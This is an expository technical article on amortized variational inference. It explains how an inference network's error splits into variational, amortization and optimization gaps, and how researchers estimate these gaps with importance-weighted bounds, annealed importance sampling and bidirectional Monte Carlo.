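# Amortization gap and variational gap in amortized Bayesian inference

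## What are a posterior, a variational family and an inference network?

Bayesian inference means calculating how probable each possible explanation is, given some data and a model of how explanations produce data. For most models of practical interest, nobody can do this calculation exactly, so people approximate it. Amortized Bayesian inference does this with a single neural network that takes any data point and outputs an answer at once, whereas older methods run a separate numerical search for every data point. Training the network takes a lot of computation, but that computation is spread over all its later uses. The network's answers have two sources of error. The set of distributions it can output may not contain the right one (the variational gap), and its output may not be the best one in that set (the amortization gap).

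### Diagnosis by Bayes' rule

Medical diagnosis is a useful running example because researchers have applied both inference networks and older methods to it. *Variational Probabilistic Inference and the QMR-DT Network* (Jaakkola and Jordan, 2011; work from 1999) describes a model with about 600 diseases and about 4,000 findings. A finding is anything a physician might learn about a patient, such as a symptom or a laboratory result. Here x stands for the findings and z for a list of yes-or-no entries, one per disease. The physician sees x but never sees z directly, so z is a latent variable.

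The model consists of a prior and a likelihood. The prior, p(z), is the probability of each combination of diseases before any findings are known. QMR-DT treats the diseases as independent in the prior, with probabilities between 2 in 100,000 and 2 in 100. The likelihood, p(x|z), is the probability of the findings given the diseases. Each disease the patient has can independently cause a given finding, with its own probability, and a small "leak" probability covers all other causes. The finding is absent only if none of these causes produces it, so its probability of being absent is the product of each cause's probability of not producing it.

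Bayes' rule turns these ingredients around to give the posterior, the probability of each combination of diseases once the findings are in:

p(z|x) = p(z) p(x|z) / p(x), where p(x) = Σ p(z) p(x|z), summed over every possible z.

The denominator p(x) is the marginal likelihood, the probability that the model gives to these findings whatever the diseases behind them.

Suppose there are only two diseases, A and B, each occurring independently with a prior probability of 10%, and a fever that appears when, and only when, the patient has at least one of them. Before the fever is observed, the patient has neither disease with probability 81%, only A with 9%, only B with 9%, and both with 1%. The fever occurs in the last three cases, so p(x) = 0.19, and dividing their probabilities by p(x) gives a posterior of about 47% for A alone, 47% for B alone and 5% for both. Observing the fever also makes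 the diseases dependent. Each now has a probability of 53%, but if a test then confirms A, the probability of B falls back to 10%, since A already accounts for the fever.

The sum in p(x) has four terms with two diseases and 2^600, more than 10^180, with 600 diseases. Shortcuts exist for negative findings, which add almost no computation because their probabilities are products that split up disease by disease. A positive finding contributes one minus such a product, and multiplying these out doubles the number of terms with each additional positive finding. Jaakkola and Jordan put the practical limit of exact algorithms, on the computers of the time, at roughly 20 positive findings. Their 48 test cases, difficult ones from clinical conferences, had a median of 36 positive findings and a maximum of 61, and they estimated that the best exact algorithm would need 50 years on average.

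*A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language* (Kim, Wiseman and Rush, 2018) points out that one can compute the sum over z by enumeration when z takes a modest number of values, and that some chain-structured models allow an efficient exact sum. But when z is a continuous vector and a neural network maps it to the data, the sum becomes an integral that nobody can compute in general.

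### Picking a nearby distribution

Variational inference approximates the exact posterior with a close match from a manageable set of distributions, called the variational family. For the diagnosis problem, a natural family is the set of distributions that treat the diseases as independent. Each member needs 600 numbers, one probability per disease, instead of the 2^600 entries of a full table. For continuous z, the usual choice is the family of Gaussians with a separate mean and variance for each coordinate. We write q for a member of the family and λ for its adjustable parameters.

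"Close" needs a definition, and the standard one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It comes in two directions:

- Reverse KL: KL(q||p) = Σ q(z) log( q(z) / p(z|x) ), an average over the approximation q.
- Forward KL: KL(p||q) = Σ p(z|x) log( p(z|x) / q(z) ), an average over the true posterior.

Both are zero when q equals the posterior and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

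The two directions can lead to very different approximations, as they do for the fever patient. Reverse KL is infinite if q puts any probability on something the posterior rules out, which here is "neither disease". An independent q can avoid "neither" only by making one disease certain. The best such q has A at 100% and B at 10% (or the reverse, which is equally good), with a reverse KL of 0.64 nats, and it is overconfident about the disease it makes certain. Forward KL instead penalizes q for giving too little probability to outcomes that are possible under the posterior. The best independent q by this measure gives each disease its correct 53%, but it therefore puts 22% on the patient having neither, which the fever excludes. Which direction to train a network on is a separate question.

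### The evidence lower bound

Minimizing reverse KL is difficult because the formula contains the posterior, which we can't compute. A short derivation gets around this problem. In it, E_q denotes an average over z drawn from q, and p(x,z) denotes p(z) p(x|z).

```
log p(x) = E_q[ log p(x) ]
         = E_q[ log( p(x,z) / p(z|x) ) ]
         = E_q[ log( p(x,z) / q(z) ) ] + E_q[ log( q(z) / p(z|x) ) ]
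```

The first line holds because log p(x) does not depend on z, so averaging leaves it alone. The second is Bayes' rule rearranged. For the third, multiply and divide by q(z) inside the logarithm and split it in two. The right-hand average is the reverse KL divergence. The left-hand one is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO, and so

log p(x) = ELBO + KL(q||p).

The ELBO contains only the prior, the likelihood and q, all of which we can evaluate, and we can estimate the average by drawing samples from q. Since KL is never negative, the ELBO can't exceed log p(x), which is why it is called the evidence lower bound. For a given model and x, log p(x) is constant, so raising the ELBO lowers the reverse KL by the same amount.

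The identity holds for the fever patient, where log p(x) = log 0.19 = −1.66 and the ELBO of the best independent q is −2.30. The difference is the 0.64 nats found above. In a realistic model, we would know only the ELBO of −2.30, and couldn't tell from it how far below log p(x) it lies.

### One search per patient

The direct way to use the ELBO is to maximize it separately for each input, which is per-instance optimization. For one patient, or one image, the procedure runs as follows:

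1. Choose starting values for λ, for instance those that make q equal to the prior.
2. Draw samples of z from q and use them to estimate the ELBO and its gradient, the direction in which changing λ raises it fastest.
3. Move λ a small step in that direction.
4. Repeat until the ELBO stops improving, then keep the resulting q as the approximate posterior for this input and start afresh on the next.

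Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, ran this procedure on images, using 100 samples for each ELBO estimate. Every 100 steps, they compared the average ELBO with the best so far, and they stopped after ten comparisons without improvement, which implies at least a thousand steps per image. Each step also requires a pass back through the generative model to get the gradient. Because this took so much computation, they did it for only 1,000 images from each of two simpler datasets and 100 images from a harder one.

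Jaakkola and Jordan's method for QMR-DT also optimizes its parameters anew for each patient, although it tightens bounds on the probability of each positive finding instead of optimizing a q through the ELBO. On the four cases small enough to solve exactly, it took 0.11 or 0.85 seconds, depending on how many findings they handled exactly, while the exact algorithm took 26.9 seconds. Optimizing separately for each patient is reasonable at that speed, but not when there are millions of inputs or when each step involves a large neural network.

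### One network for all patients

An inference network predicts λ from x instead of searching for it. The prediction is λ = f(x; φ), where φ denotes the network's weights. One can train the network on the sum of the ELBOs over a whole dataset. *A Tutorial on Parametric Variational Inference* (2023) points out that this objective is the same as before, but is now optimized over a single φ instead of N separate sets of λ, one per input.

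If a search takes K gradient steps per input, N inputs take N × K steps, and each new input takes another K. A network takes T training steps once, plus a single forward pass per input. If the steps require about the same amount of computation, the network takes less computation overall once N exceeds roughly T/K. Per-instance parameters also grow in number with the dataset, while φ stays the same size. *Probabilistic Models with Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes a trade-off between flexibility and computation, because the scheme assumes that one function can produce good λ for every x. *Dynamical Variational Autoencoders* (2020) concludes that the KL divergence from the true posterior is therefore likely to be larger than with separate fits.

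Morris (2013), in *Recognition Networks for Approximate Inference in BN2O Networks*, work from 2001, tried this on diagnosis. The original QMR-DT was not publicly available, so he built a model of similar size from its published statistics. He then drew artificial patients from the model: first the diseases, then the findings they caused, then a selection of which findings got reported. A network with 1,000 hidden units learned to predict the diseases from the reported findings, and a simpler one without hidden units did the same. Training used 10 million artificial patients for the simple network and another 10 million for the hidden units. If one training patient costs about as much as one step of a search, and a search takes a thousand steps, that investment pays off after some 20,000 real patients. (This is a crude estimate, since the thousand comes from image models, but it gives the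 order of magnitude.)

Morris compared both networks with Jaakkola and Jordan's method and with a sampling method that drew 100,000 samples per patient, on eight sets of 1,000 test cases. Both networks placed good diagnoses near the top of their lists on all but one set. The comparison somewhat favored the networks, because positive findings are much more likely to be recorded than negative ones, and the networks had learned this from their training cases while the other methods had no information about it. Morris acknowledges this advantage and for that reason included some less realistic test sets with far more negative findings.

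His training objective also differs from the ELBO. Predicting the true diseases of simulated patients amounts to minimizing forward KL, and with enough data and a flexible enough network, the outputs approach the exact probability of each disease considered separately. For the fever patient, such a network would correctly output 53% for each disease, but treating the diseases as independent would still give the 22% for "neither".

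### Where the idea came from

Morris notes that his simpler version is the same as the single-layer recognition model in the Helmholtz machine, which Peter Dayan and colleagues introduced in 1995, and that he added the hidden layer. The word "amortized" came later. Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman (2013), in *Learning Stochastic Inverses*, used it for algorithms that do computation upfront so that later queries are fast. Gershman and Goodman (2014), in *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning*, applied it to human reasoning. They call standard inference algorithms "memoryless" because they do as much work on a question the second time as the first. They found that people's answers to a simple question weakly predicted their answers to a complex question containing it (a correlation of 0.28) when the simple question came first, but not when it came second. They studied the reuse of stored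 answers, which is broader than training a network to output λ, but "amortized" became the usual term for the network approach.

### Variational autoencoders and learned models

*Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) introduced the variational autoencoder, or VAE, which made inference networks standard. Most measurements of the two gaps come from VAEs trained on small images. In these VAEs, x is an image and z is a short vector of numbers that acts as a code for the image. The prior on z is a standard Gaussian. One network, the decoder, turns a code into a probability distribution over images, which gives the likelihood p(x|z). A second network, the encoder, is the inference network. It takes an image and outputs the mean μ and standard deviation σ of a Gaussian over codes.

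Training requires the gradient of an average over q with respect to q's own parameters, and the straightforward estimate is too noisy to be useful. Kingma and Welling instead drew a noise value ε from a fixed Gaussian and set z = μ + σε. The randomness no longer depends on the encoder, so gradients can pass through z to the encoder's weights. For each image in a batch, the encoder produces μ and σ, which are combined with the noise to give a code z, and the decoder assigns the original image a probability given that code. The ELBO is the logarithm of that probability, averaged over codes, minus the KL divergence of q from the prior. It is high when the codes allow a good reconstruction and q stays close to the prior. With batches of 100 images, one noise sample per image was enough.

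Morris's model was fixed, with diseases, findings and probabilities that were set before the network was trained and did not change during training. Scientific simulators are fixed models too. A VAE's model is learned, because each training step updates the decoder along with the encoder, and this affects everything measured on a VAE. With a fixed model, log p(x) and the posterior stay constant, so the ELBO can rise only if q gets closer to the posterior. In a VAE the posterior changes during training, so the ELBO can also rise because the decoder explains the images better, or because the decoder has changed so that its posterior is easier for the encoder to match.

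## How does the error split into a variational gap and an amortization gap?

The inference gap of a network on an input x is log p(x) minus the ELBO of the distribution the network outputs for x. It equals the reverse KL divergence from the network's output to the true posterior. Cremer and colleagues separated the part of this gap due to the variational family from the part due to the network by comparing the network's output with the best distribution in the family for x.

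### The decomposition

Let q be the network's output for x, and let q* be the member of the family with the highest ELBO for that same x. This q* is what per-instance optimization would find if it always succeeded. Subtracting and adding ELBO(q*) gives

```
log p(x) − ELBO(q) = [ log p(x) − ELBO(q*) ] + [ ELBO(q*) − ELBO(q) ]
   inference gap   =     variational gap      +    amortization gap
```

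The first bracket can't be negative because no ELBO exceeds log p(x), and the second can't be negative because q belongs to the family and q* has the highest ELBO in it.

To rewrite this in KL terms, replace each ELBO with log p(x) minus the corresponding divergence. The log p(x) terms cancel, leaving

- variational gap = KL(q*||p)
- amortization gap = KL(q||p) − KL(q*||p)

The first line does not depend on the network, so any two networks that use the same family on the same model have the same variational gap for a given x. The amortization gap is how much further q lies from the posterior than q* does. This differs from the divergence between q and q*, as the following example shows.

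### An example with two correlated coordinates

Suppose the posterior over z = (z₁, z₂) is a Gaussian with mean zero, variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, and the family consists of Gaussians with independent coordinates. Margossian and Saul (2023), in *The Shrinkage-Delinkage Trade-off*, give the exact solution for problems of this kind. The best member has the same mean as the posterior, and each of its variances is 1 divided by the matching diagonal entry of the inverse covariance matrix. Here that matrix is

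```
Σ⁻¹ = (1/0.36) × [  1    −0.8 ]
                 [ −0.8    1  ]        where 0.36 = 1 − 0.8²
```

so both variances of q* are 0.36. This is also the variance that remains in z₁ once we know z₂. An independent q with the full variance of 1 would put a lot of probability where one coordinate is high and the other low, which the posterior makes unlikely. Reverse KL penalizes this heavily, so the best member is narrower than the posterior in each coordinate.

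For two n-dimensional Gaussians with the same mean, the reverse KL is ½[ trace(ΨΣ⁻¹) − ln det(ΨΣ⁻¹) − n ], where Ψ is the covariance matrix of q. For q*, the trace is 2, which cancels n = 2, and the determinant is 0.36²/0.36 = 0.36. The variational gap is therefore −½ ln 0.36 = 0.51 nats.

Suppose the network outputs the right variances but places the mean of z₁ at 0.6 instead of 0. Moving the mean by a vector d adds ½ dᵀΣ⁻¹d to the reverse KL, which here is 0.36/(2 × 0.36) = 0.50 nats. This increase is the amortization gap. The total inference gap is 1.01 nats, about half from the variational gap and half from the amortization gap.

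The 95% interval for z₁ computed from q* runs from −1.18 to 1.18 but contains only 76% of the true posterior probability. With the network's misplaced mean, that share drops to 68%.

The amortization gap depends on the direction of the network's error. If the network moves both means by 0.6 in the same direction, the gap is 0.20 nats, because the error lies along the long axis of the posterior. If it moves them by 0.6 in opposite directions, the gap is 1.80 nats. The divergence between q and q* is 1.00 nats in both cases, so it would be a poor substitute for the amortization gap.

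The gap can also be small in nats when the error in the variances is large. Margossian and Saul prove that when all pairs of coordinates have the same positive correlation, the variational gap per coordinate goes to zero as the number of coordinates grows, even though q* still understates every variance. With 64 coordinates and a correlation of 0.8, their formulas give variances of 0.20 instead of 1, but a total variational gap of 2.3 nats, which is less than 0.04 per coordinate.

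Both kinds of error also occur in real VAEs. Cremer and colleagues trained one with a two-dimensional code on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and plotted the true posteriors of four images next to the network's output and the best-fitting independent Gaussian. An independent Gaussian fitted one posterior fairly well. Another had dependent coordinates, like the example above, and a third had two separate peaks, so no independent Gaussian could match either. For the fourth image, the error came from the network, whose output barely overlapped with the true posterior.

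### Two meanings of "variational gap"

Cremer and colleagues call the part of the error due to the variational family the "approximation gap". "Variational gap" is a common alternative, but some authors use it for the whole inference gap, which is the difference between log p(x) and the ELBO. *Bounding Evidence and Estimating Log-Likelihood in VAE* (Struski, Mazur and colleagues, 2022) and *Variational Learning of Individual Survival Distributions* (2020) both use it this way. *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (2019) calls the same difference the "tightness" of the bound. In the example, the "variational gap" is 0.51 nats in the first sense and 1.01 nats in the second.

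Struski and colleagues derive an upper bound on what they call the variational gap. A badly trained network can make that bound large just as a narrow family can, so a large value is no evidence that the family is too narrow. The term can therefore mislead a reader who wants to know what to fix.

The term "variational family" can also be ambiguous. Kim and colleagues adopt the split above, in which q* ranges over all parameter values, but they also describe an inference network as restricting the family to distributions whose parameters the network can produce from the input. Taken literally, that description would require q* to be a distribution the network can output, and the variational gap would then include error from the network's limitations.

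### Separating out the optimization gap

The amortization gap as defined so far also mixes two things. A network may fail to output q* because no setting of its weights would make it do so for every input, or because training has not found the best weights. Rohleff and Schropp (2026), in *From the ELBO to Maximum Likelihood*, separate these cases. They study models from drug development in which each patient has individual parameters, such as the rate at which the body absorbs a drug, and population parameters describe how these vary between patients. An encoder maps a patient's measurements to a Gaussian over that patient's parameters. Their decomposition has three parts:

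```
variational gap   = log p(x) − best ELBO in the family
amortization gap  = best ELBO in the family − best ELBO with any encoder weights
optimization gap  = best ELBO with any encoder weights − current ELBO
```

(Strictly, "best" refers to a local optimum here, because their analysis covers a neighborhood of one good solution.)

The sum of the last two is Cremer and colleagues' amortization gap. In their slides, they attribute this gap to the network's limited capacity, but their formula also includes the error from insufficient training. We can't tell from the number alone whether the 0.50 nats in the Gaussian example come from limited capacity or insufficient training.

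Rohleff and Schropp state their version for the total over all patients. This matters because patients share the encoder's weights, so the best weights are those with the highest total ELBO. For a single patient, the third difference can be negative, since further training can raise the total while worsening that patient's fit.

Their experiment used data from 12 people who had taken the drug theophylline, with ten concentration measurements each. They compared the encoder with a version that optimizes each person's Gaussian freely, using the same number of gradient steps per iteration. The encoder leveled off sooner, after about 70 iterations instead of 160, because each change to the shared weights updates all 12 people at once. But it leveled off at a larger error, with a final ELBO 3.16 nats below the best in the family, summed over all 12 people.

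They do not report how much of the encoder's shortfall comes from amortization and how much from optimization. The free version has no amortization gap by construction, but its reported ELBOs are still about 2.5 nats short, which Rohleff and Schropp attribute to a fixed step size that keeps the parameters fluctuating around the optimum. The two runs ended at slightly different population parameters, so subtracting one shortfall from the other is only a rough guide. Still, most of the encoder's shortfall in this small experiment seems to have come from optimization, although the two-part split would count all of it as amortization gap.

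### Why the split matters

For a fixed model, only a richer variational family can reduce the variational gap. In the Gaussian example, adding a correlation parameter to the family would eliminate it. Kim and colleagues recommend richer families to reduce this gap and better optimization for each data point to reduce the amortization gap. A larger network mainly reduces the amortization gap, as Cremer and colleagues found when they enlarged their encoders. Longer training or smaller steps can reduce an optimization gap.

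A richer family does not reduce the inference gap by itself, though. If we add the correlation parameter but the network keeps outputting what it did before, the inference gap is still 1.01 nats. All of it is now amortization gap, because q* has become the true posterior. The 0.51 nats disappear only if the network learns to output the correlation.

*Three Costs of Amortizing Gaussian Process Inference with Neural Processes* (Young, 2026) analyzes a case where neither a richer variational family nor longer training would reduce the error. The task is to predict a function from n measured points. The network turns each point into features, averages these over the points, and computes a Gaussian over a latent variable z from the average. Young assumes a linear decoder, which makes the true posterior exactly Gaussian. The variational family contains this posterior, so the variational gap is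 zero.

However, the posterior variance depends on the sum of the squared features, and the network only receives the average of the features. In the simplest case, with one feature per point, a pair of points with features −1 and 1 has the same average as a pair with features 0 and 0. With a noise variance of 1, the correct posterior variance is 1/3 for the first pair and 1 for the second, but the network has to output the same variance for both. Changing the architecture to average products of features gives the network the information it needs, and the expected gap then shrinks in proportion to 1/n² instead of 1/n. With the original architecture, the gap in the one-feature case is small, approaching 1/(8n) nats when the data are informative, or about 0.01 nats for ten points, but training would not remove it.

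The gaps also have different effects when the model's parameters are learned. In Rohleff and Schropp's analysis, the variational gap generally makes the parameters that maximize the ELBO differ from those that maximize the likelihood. The amortization and optimization gaps can prevent training from reaching the ELBO's maximum, and the slope of the ELBO where training stalls is at most proportional to the square root of the sum of these two gaps. For theophylline, the variational gap was 0.06 nats and its effect on the parameters was negligible, with the two sets of best parameters agreeing to three digits.

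None of these numbers are properties of the network alone. If we keep the family and the network's mistake (one mean off by 0.6, variances equal to those of q*) and only change the correlation in the posterior, both gaps change:

| Correlation | Variances of q* | Variational gap (nats) | Amortization gap (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
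| 0.95 | 0.10 | 1.16 | 1.85 |

The same error in the mean adds ten times as much to the amortization gap when the posterior correlation is 0.95 as when it is zero. In a VAE, the posterior changes during training, so both gaps can change even if the variational family stays the same.

The choice of divergence matters at least as much. If a network outputs 53% for each of the fever patient's two diseases, its amortization gap is infinite under reverse KL and zero under forward KL. In the Gaussian example, a network that outputs the correct means and variances of 1 has an amortization gap of 0.76 nats under reverse KL and zero under forward KL.

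Researchers who work with simulators often use the forward KL. *Preconditioned Robust Neural Posterior Estimation for Misspecified Simulators* (2026), for instance, defines the amortization gap through the average of −log q over the true posterior, which equals the forward KL plus a constant that does not depend on q. Its amortization gaps are therefore not comparable to those in the VAE literature, which uses the reverse KL, even though both are in nats.

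## How can the error be measured when the true posterior is unknown?

The amortization gap is easier to measure than the variational gap because log p(x) cancels out of it. It equals ELBO(q*) − ELBO(q), and we can estimate both terms by sampling from q* and q. Here q is the network's output, and we find q* by running per-instance optimization on some inputs. If the optimization stops short of q*, the measured amortization gap is too small, and the measured variational gap too large, by the remaining difference in ELBO.

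The variational gap and the inference gap both contain log p(x), which we can't compute for the models of interest. Researchers usually estimate it with a much tighter lower bound than the ELBO, then check that estimate with an upper bound.

### Averaging the weights before taking the logarithm

Suppose z has two possible values, and for the observed x the model gives p(x,z) = 0.3 for the first and 0.1 for the second. Then p(x) = 0.4, log p(x) = −0.916, and the posterior probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25. Suppose the network outputs q = (0.5, 0.5).

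The ELBO is an average of log w, where w = p(x,z)/q(z) is the importance weight of a sample. Here w is 0.6 for the first value and 0.2 for the second, so the ELBO is ½ log 0.6 + ½ log 0.2 = −1.060. But the plain average of w is ½ × 0.6 + ½ × 0.2 = 0.4, which is exactly p(x). The ELBO falls short only because it takes the logarithm of each weight before averaging. The importance-weighted bound reduces this loss by drawing k samples from q and averaging their weights first:

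L_k = E[ log( (w₁ + … + w_k) / k ) ]

With k = 1 this is the ELBO. In the example, two samples raise the bound to −0.988, which halves the error, and ten samples raise it to −0.929. As k grows, the bound approaches log p(x). (Some researchers also train networks on L_k, but here it is only an estimator.)

The bound can converge very slowly if q is far from the posterior. Suppose q puts 99.9% on the first value and 0.1% on the second. In about 90% of runs with 100 samples, no sample takes the second value, and the estimate is −1.203. All 100 weights are then identical. People often use the variance of the weights to check accuracy, but here it is zero even though the estimate is 0.29 nats too low. Neal (1998) warns in *Annealed Importance Sampling* that the variance in the sample can be small even when the estimate is wildly inaccurate.

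This is a problem when measuring an inference network's error, because the network supplies the samples. Where its output is poor, the estimate of log p(x) is also likely to be too low, which makes the inference gap look smaller than it is.

### Annealed importance sampling

Neal's method, annealed importance sampling (AIS), replaces the single jump from a simple distribution to the posterior with many small steps. For a latent-variable model, the usual intermediate distributions are proportional to

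f_β(z) = p(z) p(x|z)^β, with β rising from 0 to 1.

At β = 0 this is the prior, and at β = 1 it is p(x,z), which is the posterior multiplied by p(x). In between, the data have only part of their normal influence. One run, called a chain, goes as follows:

1. Draw z from the prior and set the weight w to 1.
2. Raise β by a small amount δ and multiply w by p(x|z)^δ.
3. Move z at random, using a Markov chain transition that leaves the distribution for the new β unchanged. (If z already followed that distribution, it would still follow it after the move.)
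4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until β reaches 1. The final w is an estimate of p(x), and the final z is an approximate sample from the posterior.

The average of w over chains is an unbiased estimate of p(x), even if the transitions explore poorly. To see why, consider the whole path of z values that a chain visits. Imagine a second procedure that starts from an exact posterior sample and runs the same transitions in reverse while lowering β. When we divide the probability of a path under the reverse procedure by its probability under the forward one, the transition probabilities cancel, except for factors that combine into the weight:

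P_reverse(path) / P_forward(path) = w / p(x)

The left-hand side averages to 1 over forward paths, as any ratio of this form does, so w averages to p(x). AIS is therefore importance sampling on whole paths, and poor transitions make w more variable but do not bias it.

The logarithm of the estimate is biased, however. Grosse, Ghahramani and Adams (2015), in *Sandwiching the marginal likelihood using bidirectional Monte Carlo*, describe it as a stochastic lower bound. Its average is at most log p(x), and the probability that it exceeds log p(x) by b nats or more is at most e^−b, which is 0.7% for 5 nats. There is no such limit on how far it can fall below log p(x), because an unbiased estimate of p(x) can be much too low in nearly every run if it is extremely large in a few.

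In *On the Quantitative Analysis of Decoder-Based Generative Models*, Wu, Burda and colleagues (2016) compared AIS with the importance-weighted bound on VAEs trained on MNIST. Since both are lower bounds, the higher one is almost certainly closer to the truth. With continuous pixel values, the importance-weighted bound was too low by at least 33 nats on training images and 187 nats on test images. (Their table of test results implies 165 nats for the larger VAE and 219 for the smaller.) The importance-weighted bounds in that table used 200,000 samples per image and took about as long to compute as AIS. On MNIST with black-and-white pixels, the difference was only about 1 nat.

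AIS can start from the encoder's q instead of the prior. Wu and colleagues got about the same estimates this way with a tenth as many intermediate distributions. But Cremer and colleagues started from the prior so that their estimate of log p(x) would not depend on the encoder they were evaluating.

### An upper bound from an exact posterior sample

A good upper bound is much harder to obtain than a good lower bound, because it requires not only finding regions where p(x,z) is large but also ruling out any others. Grosse, Ghahramani and Adams addressed this with bidirectional Monte Carlo, which runs AIS forwards for the lower bound and backwards for the upper bound. The backward chain is the reverse procedure from the proof above, starting from an exact posterior sample and lowering β to 0. Its weight is an unbiased estimate of 1/p(x), so by the same argument as before, minus the logarithm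 of this weight is a stochastic upper bound on log p(x).

The two-state example shows the simplest version, with no intermediate distributions. The lower bound averages log w over q, and the upper bound averages it over the posterior:

| Quantity | Calculation | Value | Distance from log p(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper bound | 0.75 log 0.6 + 0.25 log 0.2 | −0.785 | 0.131 = KL(p‖q) |
| log p(x) | log 0.4 | −0.916 | 0 |
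| Lower bound (ELBO) | 0.5 log 0.6 + 0.5 log 0.2 | −1.060 | 0.144 = KL(q‖p) |

The width of this sandwich bound is 0.275 nats, the sum of the two KL divergences. This holds in general. We already know that the ELBO is log p(x) − KL(q||p). Replacing p(x,z) with p(x) p(z|x) in the upper bound gives

E_p[ log( p(x,z)/q(z) ) ] = log p(x) + E_p[ log( p(z|x)/q(z) ) ] = log p(x) + KL(p||q).

Intermediate distributions between q and the posterior bring the lower and upper bounds closer together. With n equal steps of β and perfect transitions, the bounds are 0.275/n apart, so two steps give −0.987 and −0.849. Real transitions are imperfect, so z lags behind the changing distribution and the bounds converge more slowly.

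This still requires an exact posterior sample, which Grosse and colleagues get from simulated data. If we draw z from the prior and then x from p(x|z), the pair (z, x) has the same joint distribution as if we had drawn x from p(x) first and then z from the posterior p(z|x). So the z that generated x is an exact posterior sample for that x. Likewise, the diseases Morris drew for each artificial patient are an exact posterior sample given the findings they led to.

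This provides one exact posterior sample per simulated x, which is enough for an upper bound on log p(x). An approximate sample is not enough, because the supposed upper bound can fall below log p(x) if the sampler has missed an important region of the posterior.

### What the width says about posterior samples

With intermediate distributions, the expected width no longer equals the sum of the two KL divergences, but it is still an upper bound. Grosse, Ancha and Roy (2016), in *Measuring the reliability of MCMC inference with bidirectional Monte Carlo*, proved that the expected width is at least KL(q||p) + KL(p||q), where q is now the distribution of the final z in a forward chain. The bound holds because the width measures how much forward and reverse chains differ over their whole paths, and the final states can't differ by more than that.

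A limit of this kind could be too loose to be useful. The 2016 paper therefore tested it on a grid of 49 states, where both quantities can be computed exactly. One target had mild random variation between states, another had such strong variation that it broke up into separate peaks, and a third had four regions with a barrier between them. With 1,000 intermediate distributions, the results were:

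| Target distribution | True sum of KL divergences (nats) | Width (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Mild random | 0.005 | 0.071 |
| Strong random | 1.84 | 2.31 |
| Four regions with a barrier | 1.09 | 1.18 |

The width was more than ten times too large for the mild target, but still small enough to show that the samples were good. For the two difficult targets, it was within about 26% and 9% of the true value.

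### Validation on image models

To compute the variational gap, Cremer and colleagues estimated log p(x) with both AIS and the importance-weighted bound and took the higher estimate. They ran AIS with 100 chains and 10,000 intermediate distributions per chain. Each transition consisted of ten small moves that used the decoder's gradient. This required 10 million gradient evaluations per image, 100 times as many as a 1,000-step search for q* with 100 samples per step.

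They then checked AIS with bidirectional Monte Carlo on images that their VAEs had generated. On 1,000 images each for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (a similar dataset of clothing), the upper and lower bounds were within 0.1 nat of each other. They could not validate the estimates for CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs, in a reasonable amount of time, so they used a simplified version in which each color channel of each pixel was reduced to one bit. For this version, the bounds were within 1 nat on 100 generated images.

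An uncertainty of 0.1 nats matters little when the gaps are several nats, but it would be too large for a case like Rohleff and Schropp's theophylline model, where the variational gap was 0.06 nats.

Wu and colleagues found that the width depends a lot on the model. They tested six models, each on 1,000 simulated images, with 16 chains and 10,000 intermediate distributions. Their text gives widths below 1 nat for five of the six, although their table lists two of these at 1.15 and 1.54. The width was about 10 nats for the sixth, a generative adversarial network (GAN), which has a decoder but no encoder. The widths differed even though all six models were trained on the same digits, so success on one model doesn't show that the same AIS settings will work on another.

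### When simulated data differ from real data

All these validations use data that the model generated. For a real image we have no exact posterior sample, so we can compute only the lower bound. Cremer and colleagues acknowledge that their check assumes simulated images roughly match real ones.

The GAN shows how this assumption can fail. Among 100 images that Wu and colleagues generated from it, 37 were ones and only one was a two, while each digit makes up about a tenth of MNIST. A validation on the GAN's output would therefore include almost no twos, which were the most difficult digit for the models in the study. Suppose AIS was 10 nats too low on every two and exact on all other digits. The average error would then be about 0.1 nats on the generated images but about 1 nat on the real ones.

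The problem is probably less severe for VAEs. When Wu and colleagues drew approximate posterior samples for real images and decoded them, both VAEs reproduced nearly all of the images, while the GANs failed on some. A model that can't reproduce an image will rarely generate one like it. But the VAEs also reproduced a few test images poorly, and the validation is least informative about such images.

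Grosse and colleagues (2016) propose a partial remedy. They estimate the model's hyperparameters, such as the noise level, from the real data and then simulate new data with these values. With an increasing number of steps, they compute both bounds on the simulated data and only the lower bound on the real data. If the two lower bounds level off at about the same rate, the real data are probably no harder for the sampler than the simulated data.

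They tried this on a linear regression with real data from a health survey, and the two curves did level off at about the same rate. They say they know of no rigorous test and would prefer a stronger one. The check can expose a dataset that is obviously harder, but if every chain misses the same region of the posterior on the real data, the curve will still level off, only at too low a value. One regression is also weak evidence about image models, whose posteriors can be much more complicated.

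If AIS does worse on real data than on simulated data, its estimate of log p(x) will be too low. This makes the variational gap look too small but doesn't affect the measured amortization gap. An incomplete search for q* biases the comparison in the opposite direction, because it counts some of the amortization gap as part of the variational gap. Comparing the two gaps is therefore reliable only if both the AIS estimate and the search have converged.

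### Comparison with a trusted sampler

Another option is to give up on exact posterior samples and compare the network with a slow sampler that we trust. Cusumano-Towner and Mansinghka (2017), in *AIDE*, developed a way of doing this on real data. Their auxiliary inference divergence estimator (AIDE) estimates the sum of both KL divergences between a "gold-standard" algorithm g and the algorithm under test:

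D = E_g[ log( g(z)/q(z) ) ] + E_q[ log( q(z)/g(z) ) ]

An inference network's q(z) is easy to evaluate, but g(z) for a sampler like AIS is not, because many internal paths can lead to the same final z. AIDE estimates g(z) by sampling paths that could have produced a given final z, which for AIS means running the chain in reverse. Errors in this step can only raise the expected estimate of D, so that expectation is an upper bound on D. More reverse runs can tighten the bound.

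If g is the exact posterior, D is the width of the simple sandwich, which is 0.275 nats in the two-state example. The inference gap, as defined for VAEs, makes up only 0.144 nats of that width, so D does not directly measure the gap.

Including the forward KL helps, however, because the reverse KL can be small even when q misses part of the posterior. If q matches the posterior except that it omits a region with a quarter of the probability, the reverse KL is only −log 0.75 = 0.29 nats, while the forward KL is infinite. Cusumano-Towner and Mansinghka demonstrated this on a posterior with two peaks. A sampler that missed one peak looked nearly converged according to its estimate of log p(x), but AIDE detected the missing peak.

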